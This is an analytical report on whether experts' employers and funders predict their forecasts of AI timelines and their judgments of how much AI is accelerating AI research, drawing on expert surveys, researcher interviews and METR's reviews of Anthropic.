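# Employer and funding affiliation as predictors of experts' claims about AI progress

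## Affiliations, claims and four explanations of a gap

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how soon AI systems will match people at most intellectual work, and about whether AI is already speeding up the research that improves it. Some work for the companies that build the most capable systems. Others work at universities, at non-profits whose donors want to reduce the risks of AI, or at firms that would benefit if AI fell short of expectations. An expert's affiliation means their current employer and their main sources of income or research funding. If affiliation predicts what experts say, a listener needs to know why before deciding how much weight to give a claim.

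Two experts draw different conclusions from the fact that AI models write code well. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports anonymous interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. One of them, a research scientist at a large AI company, thought that a model which is very good at coding is almost a good AI researcher already, and needs only a little more work to become a superhuman one. The scientist argued that human time stops holding progress back once models can judge their own answers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects human time to remain the bottleneck in AI research. He wrote in September 2026 that many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, but that they still need engineers and ship only moderately faster, and that it remains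 unclear whether users get better software. He expects AI research to go the same way, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people staying busy with the work in between that nobody can specify.

The two statements were made a year apart, and the scientist may have changed their mind since, but the disagreement continues in much the same terms. Narayanan was commenting on a chart from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The chart tracks the share of the company's AI research and development (R&D) that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. He saw no sign of runaway progress in it. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) took the same rise as evidence that companies are handing important decisions to AI agents, and asked policymakers to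 step in.

### Who belongs to which group

Lab employees are employed by frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models. Academics hold posts or study for doctorates at universities. Safety-funded researchers get their salary or grants mainly from funders concerned with severe risks from AI. Industry sceptics work in or close to the AI industry and publicly doubt that current methods will soon reach human-level ability.

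The label "industry sceptic" differs from the others because it describes what people say as well as who pays them. Industry sceptics expect slow progress by definition, so this cannot be a finding about them. One can still ask whether they stand to gain from being believed.

The groups also overlap. Sam McCandlish co-founded Anthropic and leads much of its safety work, according to his post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He is therefore both a safety researcher and an employee of a lab, one that was planning to sell shares to the public that month. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but the labs give it access to models and free usage, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research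 group says*. A professor who owns shares in a lab is both an academic and an investor.

Field and colleagues put each of their interviewees in a single category: seven current lab employees, four former ones, nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from non-profits. This makes the chart easy to read, but it would hide shares held by a professor or kept by a former employee after leaving. A survey designed to measure the effect of affiliation should probably record employer, funding and shareholdings separately and allow several labels per person.

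### Timelines and acceleration judgments

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. An acceleration judgment is a claim about whether, and by how much, AI is speeding up AI research itself. Acceleration judgments mostly concern the present, and lab employees can look at company records that outsiders can't see. Nobody has records of the future events that timelines forecast, so inside knowledge seems a better explanation for a gap in acceleration judgments than for a gap in timelines.

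People use "by how much" for different quantities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the code output of the company's engineers at eight times the 2021–2025 average. In informal polls on the chat service Slack, Anthropic staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. After eleven weeks with the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. All of these could be true, since they describe code volume, the speed people feel they work at and the pace at which models improve. Much of Narayanan's objection to the chart is that readers too readily infer faster progress from the handing over of tasks, and an explosion from faster progress.

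People who believe AI will greatly speed up research usually expect advanced AI sooner, but the two beliefs are only loosely related. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where participants from labs, universities, government and civil society compared scenarios. In one, AI takes over more and more of the research and progress compounds. In another, AI takes over just as much, but capabilities level off because each round of work yields too little to drive the next.

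Both kinds of claim rely on a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at about 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes for 80%. The hours measure human labour, not how long a model can work unattended, a misreading that METR (2026) corrected in a note by one of the measure's main authors. The lab scientist who expected coding models to become researchers also said that, if the trend was real, one could predict when models would reach 40 hours.

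Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on other topics in earlier tournaments, are a useful comparison group because few of them have careers that depend on AI. They also have access only to public information.

### Reports and beliefs

What an expert says and what the expert believes can come apart, so it helps to write them separately:

$$\text{report} = \text{belief} + \text{deliberate distortion}$$

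The belief rests on prior views, public evidence and private evidence, where private evidence means information about AI progress that the expert's employer has and the public does not. For a yes-or-no claim, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising probabilities) combines them by multiplication:

$$\text{odds of belief} = \text{prior odds} \times L_{\text{public}} \times L_{\text{private}}$$

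Each $L$ is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An expert with no private evidence has $L_{\text{private}} = 1$.

The public evidence term, $L_{\text{public}}$, depends on how a person thinks AI works, although the formula makes it look like a fixed number that everybody shares. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a limit on general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that would soon be fixed. Both camps can explain away most awkward findings in this way, and the workshop concluded that new data might not settle the argument in advance.

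Usually only the report is visible. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a partial exception, because METR read both the public and the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public version as putting the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

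None of this proves that anyone meant to mislead, since companies trim public documents for many reasons. But it is evidence against the assumption that labs always overstate their progress. A company may have reason to overstate its progress before selling shares or to understate it to stay under a safety threshold.

### Four explanations

If lab employees and academics give different answers, the cause could be selection, private evidence, stakes, social pressure at work, or any mixture of these.

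Selection is a difference between groups that existed before people joined them or answered the survey. The model represents it as a difference in priors. Lab employees told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. If so, many people at the labs would expect short timelines even if nobody learned anything there. Selection also affects who answers surveys, and 25 of the 182 researchers Field and colleagues invited took part.

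Private evidence is the explanation most flattering to the labs. It has some support, since labs routinely use new models for their own research before releasing them. A former lab scientist told Field and colleagues that people inside have watched the speed of progress first-hand and have seen a series of sceptical arguments turn out false. Only part of that is private evidence, because outsiders could also watch those arguments fail. Seeing progress first-hand may also persuade insiders because the experience is vivid.

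A stake is anything an expert gains or loses, in money, career or standing, if a claim is believed. The more sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. But every group has stakes. An academic may have built a research programme on the shortcomings of current methods, a safety-funded researcher depends on funders who take severe risks seriously, and an industry sceptic may be selling the alternative. Nor does working for a lab push everyone the same way on every claim. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in his own name notes that David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind were both sceptical of METR's finding about Anthropic. (They work for Anthropic's competitors, so one could tell a story about stakes there as well.)

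In this model, a stake can bias either an expert's report or the belief behind it. The report is biased when the expert says something they don't believe. A biased belief requires no lie, because the expert has come to believe the convenient thing and reports it sincerely. Such a belief can form as the expert checks unwelcome results twice and welcome ones once, remembers the demonstrations that worked, and spends time with colleagues who have the same stake. More ambiguous evidence leaves more room for this, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) much of the important evidence had several plausible readings. Trusting an expert not to lie therefore addresses only the first kind of bias.

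A conflict of interest is a stake that could bias what someone believes or says, whether or not it does. Finding one shows that bias is possible but does not show how large it is. Sincere experts with no stake also make mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it gave little weight to a staff survey about help from AI, partly because METR's own previous research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

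Social pressure at work is easy to confuse with a stake in a claim. Someone with a stake benefits when others believe the claim, while social pressure rewards or punishes people for making it, even if nobody is persuaded. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk looking like "a bit of a crackpot". A professor described a culture in which anyone who isn't criticising seems not to know enough. Lab employees reported the reverse, saying that their leaders bring up the subject and encourage staff to discuss it. Such pressure can keep people from saying what they think, and after a few years it may well change their views.

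These accounts are useful for generating hypotheses but poor for measurement, because they come from a small, non-random sample of people explaining themselves and their rivals, and one author did the interpretive coding alone.

### A worked example

In an invented example, lab staff put the probability that AI will do most AI research by a given date at 50%, and academics put it at 30%.

In the pure private-evidence case, everyone starts from the same prior and public evidence, which together give the claim a 30% probability, or odds of 3 to 7. Lab staff have also seen an unreleased model do things that are $7/3$ (about 2.3) times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 1 to 1, so lab staff believe and report 50%. In the pure interest case, lab staff have no extra evidence. They believe 30% but report 50% because the higher figure serves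 their interests.

A listener who starts at 30% should move all the way to 50% in the private-evidence case and should not move at all in the interest case. The survey looks identical in both. Other causes can produce it too:

| Cause of the gap | Lab staff believe | Lab staff say | Academics believe | Academics say | A listener at 30% should |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% | move to 50% |
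| Stake bends the report | 30% | 50% | 30% | 30% | stay at 30% |
| Stake bends the belief | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% | stay at 30% |
| Selection | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% | move only if lab staff had the better priors |
| Social pressure on academics | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% | move to 50% |

In the social-pressure row, the distortion is in the academics' claims. People who treat the university answer as the neutral baseline and try to explain only the lab answer will miss this case.

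Private evidence, beliefs biased by self-interest, and selection all give the same four percentages. Everyone is sincere in all three cases, so even a perfect lie detector could not tell them apart. Anonymity or payment for accuracy can help against deliberate distortion, but separating the three sincere cases requires surveys that vary what people know or what they stand to gain.

A listener who can't tell which explanation is right can weight them by probability. Suppose private evidence and interest are the only candidates, and let $q$ be the probability that private evidence explains the gap. The listener's estimate should then be $30 + 20q$ per cent. At $q = 0.5$ that is 40 per cent, a sensible hedge, though it is ten points away from the correct figure under either explanation.

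The argument over METR's finding was largely about $q$. Staff at the labs had been saying for months that what they saw inside pointed to fast progress. When METR looked and broadly agreed, many people were surprised, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, asked why they had not already assumed that insiders were reacting to real information. He adds that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it harder to attribute their conclusion to selection. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public has a second report, from people with different stakes, but still can't check the evidence. That second report should raise $q$ for claims about acceleration at Anthropic, but much less for a lab employee's forecast of when AI will match people at everything.

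## How far the groups differ on when advanced AI will arrive

Comparing timelines by affiliation requires asking people with different employers the same question, with the same definition. Most surveys of AI experts before 2025 recruited people who had published papers at leading AI conferences, regardless of employer. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies forecasting, began a monthly survey that covers several professions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first three rounds, with forecasts from 339 experts. People in the AI industry made much the same predictions as computer scientists, economists and policy researchers.

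This is good evidence against the common belief that people who work in AI expect faster progress than everyone else. It is much weaker evidence about frontier labs, because few industry respondents worked at one.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI sorts the experts on the panel, usually called LEAP, into four categories by the main affiliation they give when they enrol. A well-cited academic who moved to a lab before enrolling therefore counts as industry.

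| Category | Experts | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 professors, plus younger researchers and staff of research institutions |
| Industry | 76 | 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia; 21 at other leading or well-funded AI companies, or contributors to leading models; 35 others |
| Economists | 68 | 54 professors, plus others |
| Policy | 119 | Researchers at think tanks and institutes such as Brookings, RAND, Epoch AI, GovAI and AI Now |

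These categories measure affiliation only loosely. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so probably fewer than 20 respondents work at frontier labs. The policy category combines safety-funded researchers with people at general think tanks and at institutes focused on different concerns. If the safety-funded researchers expected advanced AI early and the others expected it late, the category's median would not show that difference.

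Each round has five or six questions, most of them about specific signs of progress, such as the best AI score on FrontierMath (a set of very hard mathematics problems), the share of American work hours that people do with help from generative AI, or the share of ride-hailing trips in driverless cars. FRI pays experts about $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. It calculates the prizes with a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters maximize their expected prize by reporting what they believe. An industry employee who changes an answer to please an employer therefore gives up a little expected prize money, though probably not enough to matter to someone on a lab salary.

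Murphy and colleagues compared the four categories on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly means more progress. The forecasts come from 14 questions, many with several dates and with separate low, middle and high estimates. Comparing all six pairs of categories on each forecast gave 408 comparisons, of which 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. About 20 would be significant by chance if the categories did not differ at all. Murphy and colleagues call the result "similar to what you would expect from chance" and find no systematic difference between the categories.

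Is 32 really close to 20? If the 408 tests were independent, the count would vary by luck with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{408 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 4.4$$

and 32 would be 2.6 standard deviations too high, which happens about once in a hundred times. But the tests are far from independent. The same people answered most of the questions, a person's low, middle and high estimates move together, and the same computer scientists appear in three of the six pairs. Suppose, as a cautious guess, that the 408 tests carry as much information as 42 independent ones (14 questions times three separate contrasts between four groups). The share of significant results would then vary by about 3.4 percentage points, and 7.8% would be less than one standard deviation above 5%. So the count is compatible with pure luck, and also with a few real differences. It doesn't show whether industry was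 on the faster side when differences did appear.

Differences among individual experts on the panel are much easier to see than differences between groups. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. Whether an expert is an economist or works in industry is a very weak predictor of which of these quarters they belong to.

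LEAP's 60 superforecasters did differ from its experts, predicting significantly less progress in 26% of the forecasts and significantly more in 4%. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, compared with 8% for the median superforecaster. But superforecasters expected AI to have a larger role in drug discovery by 2040 than experts did. This comparison pooled all 339 experts, so it could detect smaller gaps than the comparisons between categories.

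### How large a gap LEAP could have missed

A finding of no difference is only as good as the survey's chance of finding one. For two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, the smallest gap that a survey will usually find is approximately

$$d_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the group averages, measured in standard deviations of individual answers. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

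Take the 20 people at the five leading companies and compare them with 60 people from another category. Sixty is a realistic number for one round: Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) had 63 computer scientists and 60 economists. The formula gives

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{60}} \approx 0.72$$

A gap of 0.72 standard deviations is large. One LEAP question asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress since the survey as "rapid". The middle half of the experts answered between 10% and 30%, which suggests a standard deviation of around 15 percentage points. Lab staff would therefore have to answer about 11 points higher than the comparison group before the survey could be expected to detect a difference. If the true gap were half that size, the survey would have less than a 30% chance of detecting it.

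| Comparison | Group sizes | Smallest gap found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All industry respondents and all computer scientists | 76 and 76 | 0.45 standard deviations |
| Staff of the five companies and one other category | 20 and 60 | 0.72 |
| Staff of the five companies and every other LEAP expert | 20 and 319 | 0.65 |
| A hypothetical survey with 200 on each side | 200 and 200 | 0.28 |
| A hypothetical survey with 400 on each side | 400 and 400 | 0.20 |

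Adding more outsiders hardly helps, as the third row shows. The shortage is of lab employees.

The published comparisons are even less sensitive to a lab effect than the second row suggests, because they treat all 76 industry respondents as one group. If the 20 people at the five companies answered a full standard deviation higher than everyone else, and the other 56 industry respondents did not differ from academics, the industry average would rise by only $20/76$, or 0.26 standard deviations. A single comparison with the computer scientists would miss a difference of that size roughly two times in three. On the question about rapid progress, lab staff could therefore have answered 15 points higher than everyone else with little visible effect on the published comparison.

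This arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that each LEAP respondent answers many questions, and someone who expects fast progress on one will often expect it on others. Averaging each person's answers into a single score would reduce the noise and reveal a smaller gap than any one question can, whereas counting significant results question by question loses some of that information. FRI already knows which respondents work at the leading labs, since it uses this to weight its results, so it could compare their average scores with those of other respondents, though with 20 people the result would still be rough.

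Someone who believed in a moderate gap before reading LEAP has little reason to stop believing in it, although none of this is evidence that lab staff expect faster progress. LEAP does give reason to doubt that the AI industry as a whole has very different expectations from economists.

### The survey of economic effects

A second, smaller survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked for much more detail and took eight hours on average to complete. It collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on AI risk, paid for this survey and helped to pay for LEAP. The main sources on whether affiliation matters therefore share a funder that also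 supports work on AI risk, although the LEAP team includes sceptics of rapid progress such as Narayanan.

The respondents assigned probabilities to three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can write literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

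| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (69) | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI industry and policy researchers together (52) | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters (38) | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public (401) | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The people who work on AI gave the rapid scenario a probability two percentage points higher than the economists did. Based on the spread of the answers, a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 6 points, where a negative value means the economists' estimate was higher. The public gave the scenario the highest probability, so a high estimate is weak evidence that someone works in the industry.

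The LEAP panel took a shortened version of the same survey in February 2026. The median LEAP economist gave the rapid scenario 20%, against 10% for the median economist in the original sample. Industry and policy people gave 23% in LEAP and 15% in the original. The two groups therefore differed by three points in LEAP and five in the original, while the two samples of economists differed by ten. Some of the gap between the economist samples may be due to timing, since most of the original sample could have answered months earlier. Even so, which economists reply seems to matter at least as much as whether the respondent is an economist.

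The tables combine industry and policy respondents under the label "AI experts", which hides any difference between lab employees and researchers who may be paid to study the risks the labs pose. Even if the tables separated them, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 0.78 standard deviations or more, because the groups have 27 and 25 people.

Karger and colleagues also asked what the experts disagree about. They used a variance decomposition, which splits the total spread of the forecasts into parts with different causes. Let $Y$ be economic growth, $I$ the forecaster and $R$ whether the rapid scenario happens. Then

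$$V[Y] = \underbrace{E[V(Y \mid R, I)]}_{\text{each person's own uncertainty}} + \underbrace{E[V(E[Y \mid R, I] \mid R)]}_{\text{disagreement about effects}} + \underbrace{V[E(Y \mid R)]}_{\text{which scenario happens}}$$

For growth in 2050, across all the experts, the first part is 69% of the total. The second part, disagreement between experts about growth in a given scenario, is 26%. The third is under 5%, and most of that is individuals' uncertainty about which scenario will happen. Disagreement between experts about the likelihood of the rapid scenario makes up only 0.3%.

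Experts still disagree about timelines. The middle half of the industry and policy respondents gave the slow scenario probabilities from 16.5% to 60%. The calculation does not show otherwise, because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios and measures how much each kind of disagreement matters for growth. But the result helps explain why people can seem to disagree about timelines when they don't. If the rapid scenario happens, the median AI expert expects annual growth of 5.3% around 2050 and the median economist expects 3.5%. An economist who says that AI will change less than the industry claims may have the same timeline as the industry but a different view of how economies absorb new technology.

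### Dates for general intelligence

Neither of those results gives a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work. LEAP's eighth round, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, included a question about that date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

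The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Newspapers and blogs tend to quote the 2050 without the condition. Multiplying through gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date by which AGI is more likely than not falls in the late 2050s. (This combines medians from different questions, so it is only approximate.)

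The superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier year, 2047. Asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. In the first three rounds, the superforecasters had usually predicted slower progress than the experts. Their earlier dates here fit poorly with the theory that careers in AI inflate forecasts, since few superforecasters have such careers. However, the experts are a mixed group, and the published figures do not separate lab staff from economists.

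The answers to those two questions also show how much a forecast date depends on the definition used. In the same weeks, the same panel put reliable eight-hour software work in 2030 and AGI in 2050. An expert who says "human-level AI by 2030" and means the software tasks could therefore agree completely with one who says "2050" and means every office job.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. In 2022, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, the median date was 2047. Answers differed substantially when the surveys described the target in another way, for example as the full automation of jobs. Because the median date moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys, any gap between a lab leader's 2025 forecast and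 a 2022 survey partly reflects when each was made. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts from five types of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years.

Müller and Bostrom made an early comparison between groups in a survey from the early 2010s, now republished as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They asked for the year by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040 among people at a conference on AGI and 2050 among the 100 most-cited AI authors. The conference attendees had the earlier median, as one might expect of people who presumably think AGI is worth discussing, but the mean answers were almost the same, at 2073 and 2072. A few very late dates pulled up the mean in each group, and individual answers had standard deviations of more than a century.

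The Pew Research Center's survey of AI experts is less useful here because, as Murphy and colleagues point out, it asked for opinions about the next twenty years rather than forecasts of anything measurable. It therefore gives no dates to compare across employers.

### What the public forecasts are forecasts of

Public debate suggests much larger gaps between the groups than the surveys show, and much of that impression comes from a few named people. The table compares their forecasts with the survey medians. The statements by Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis come from the collection in the LEAP paper. Zuckerberg's is from Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, and the forecasts by Lifland and Erdil are from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

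| Who | Affiliation | Date of forecast | Expected arrival | What is supposed to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | January 2025 | 2026 or 2027 | Systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" |
| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | January 2025 | Probably before January 2029 | "AGI", without a definition |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | December 2024 | Increasingly likely by the end of 2025 | AI more intelligent than any single person |
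| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | December 2024 | By 2030, almost certainly | AI more intelligent than all people combined |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | August 2025 | 2030 to 2035, perhaps early in that range | A system with all human cognitive capabilities |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Head of Meta | 2025 | "In sight" | Superintelligence |
| Eli Lifland | AI Futures Project, a safety non-profit | Not stated | Median around 2031 | AGI |
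| Ege Erdil | Co-founder of Mechanize, an AI start-up | Not stated | Several decades away | Human-level AI |
| LEAP superforecasters | Mostly outside AI | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | AGI as FRI defines it |
| LEAP experts | Mixed | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | AGI as FRI defines it |
| AI researchers | Mixed | 2023 | 2047 | Machines that outperform people at every task |

Murphy and colleagues write that the lab leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. That range excludes Hassabis, whom they quote in the same paper as predicting it between 2030 and 2035. The lab heads' predictions span about a decade, even though they have similar jobs and similar reasons to sound confident.

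Definitions explain more of the gap in some cases than in others. Altman gave no definition. If he meant something like reliable day-long software work, his date is within about two years of the median LEAP expert's, but if he meant FRI's version of AGI, they are more than twenty years apart. Zuckerberg's statement has no date to compare. Amodei's target is about as demanding as FRI's, so most of the twenty-odd years between him and the LEAP median must be real disagreement. Definitions also don't explain why Musk gave one of the earliest dates, since he described the hardest target.

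The figure most often used to represent experts in this comparison is a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, which Murphy and colleagues set against the lab leaders' claims. Readers objected, in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), that the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best description of the world at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. FRI then changed the wording in its report. The two questions can have very different answers. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of a divided panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% while giving rapid progress almost no chance.

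The scenario also doesn't fully match what the executives said. In the version Karger and colleagues used, rapid progress includes robots that can help in any home. An executive who expects AI to outdo people at all desk work by 2027 but expects robots to lag could fairly choose "moderate".

Lifland and Erdil both work outside the frontier labs, and their timelines are further apart than those of any two groups in LEAP. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress. According to Epoch AI, the important difference between them is how much they think the standard AI tests measure, rather than how quickly they expect scores to rise. Someone can expect excellent scores next year and still have a long timeline if they believe the tests leave out most of what makes human workers useful. Erdil's affiliation is also a poor predictor of his view, since he helped found an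 AI company but argues for long timelines.

The remaining source of exaggeration is the choice of people to compare. Gizmodo's headline contrasts "Big Tech" with "the average expert", but the panel of 339 experts included 20 employees of five leading companies, including Meta. The contrast is between a handful of chief executives and the middle of that panel. Chief executives are unusual even within their own companies. Several of them founded a lab, which few people would do if they expected little progress for thirty years, and journalists quote them most when they say something striking.

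Comparing the most extreme forecasts in one group with the median of another produces a gap even when the groups are identical. If 20 forecasts are drawn at random from a bell curve, the earliest is on average 1.9 standard deviations from the middle. This is more than twice the smallest gap that LEAP could reliably have detected between its 20 leading-company employees and another category. The executives' forecasts may also reflect private evidence or a stake in being believed. Finding out whether ordinary lab employees share their timelines would require anonymously asking a few hundred of them the same question as a few hundred academics.

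## How far the groups differ on whether AI is speeding up AI research

None of the surveys above asked lab employees and academics how much AI is speeding up AI research. The closest comparison comes from interviews by Field and colleagues, in which lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI systems that can do AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The interviews are weak evidence about how much AI was already helping, because the sample was very small and the conversations were mainly about where automation is heading.

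### What the 25 researchers expected

All the current and former lab employees were research scientists. The nine academics were three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students, so most of them were junior.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field asked how participants expected AI to accelerate AI research and whether they expected an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last until the process no longer needs people. Field followed up by asking whether there is a fairly clear, continuous path from today's systems to automated research, or whether large obstacles remain that would take what one lab scientist called a "quantum leap" to overcome.

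Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, counted 21 participants who clearly addressed whether AI faces major obstacles to matching the work of human AI researchers. Twelve of them expected existing scaling trends to continue until AI can match that work. Current lab researchers clustered at this "clear path" end of the range. Academics were spread across it, with several naming major obstacles. The four former lab researchers had mixed views, and most people from non-profits and the rest of industry expected major obstacles.

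With groups this small, even a wide split could be due to chance. Suppose six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path (invented numbers). If the two groups held the same views, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in seven. Even if all seven lab researchers saw a clear path, the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if no more than four of the nine academics did too.

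Some individuals also don't fit the pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, describing it as a huge search through possible training choices. A doctoral student, by contrast, doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. But the same student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of pre-training models (the first and largest stage of training) within one or two years. So someone can expect major obstacles to full automation and still expect AI to speed up research soon.

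The participants agreed on more than the split suggests. Seventeen described much the same sequence, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then helps with research and eventually does it alone. Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least four of the nine academics did. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although sixteen expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Field says people accept the "self-improvement" but argue about the "recursive" part, meaning whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

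### Problems with the sample and the coding

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They found seven of the participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and contacts. Many of those contacts came from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. Lab researchers who know people at a safety programme may well think about self-improvement more than their colleagues do, and a search for papers on intelligence explosions will miss academics who find the subject uninteresting. It's hard to tell whether these two biases together make the gap look larger or smaller.

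Some of the apparent gap between labs and universities could be a gap between Silicon Valley and other places. One of the three professors worked at a Chinese university and reported that people in China consider an intelligence explosion impossible or years away. A doctoral student contrasted "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset" with the scepticism in Europe.

Field alone developed the categories used to sort participants' answers, but for the charts that compare affiliations, Claude read each transcript and classified the participant's position. The example prompt in the paper gives Claude the participant's type of organisation along with the transcript. If the prompt for the "clear path" question did the same, Claude could have resolved ambiguous answers using assumptions about what lab staff and academics think. This might not have changed the results, but it is a flaw in a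 study of whether affiliation predicts opinion. Repeating the classification without the affiliations, with a few human readers as a check, would take little work.

### How participants explained the gap

Participants attributed the difference between the groups to first-hand experience at the labs, believers leaving academia, the risk of ridicule in academia, and the labs' need to please investors. Field adds that very high salaries and large research budgets attract believers to the labs, and that many AI researchers had not expected models as good as GPT-5 (an OpenAI model from August 2025) so early.

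Lab staff have an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that they know more, and sceptics have a reason to prefer the one about investors. Accounts that are unflattering to the speaker's own side therefore deserve more weight. Lab employees themselves brought up the believers who move there from academia, which suggests that their colleagues held some of their opinions before taking the job. The professor's remark about academia's culture of criticism deserves more weight for the same reason, as does a doctoral student's view that most AI researchers don't even think about the problem.

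By contrast, a lab scientist made the claim that academics who discuss self-improvement could "lose funding or something". Another lab scientist found it ironic that academics seemed "less clued in" than many politicians. Both may be right, but neither was describing their own workplace.

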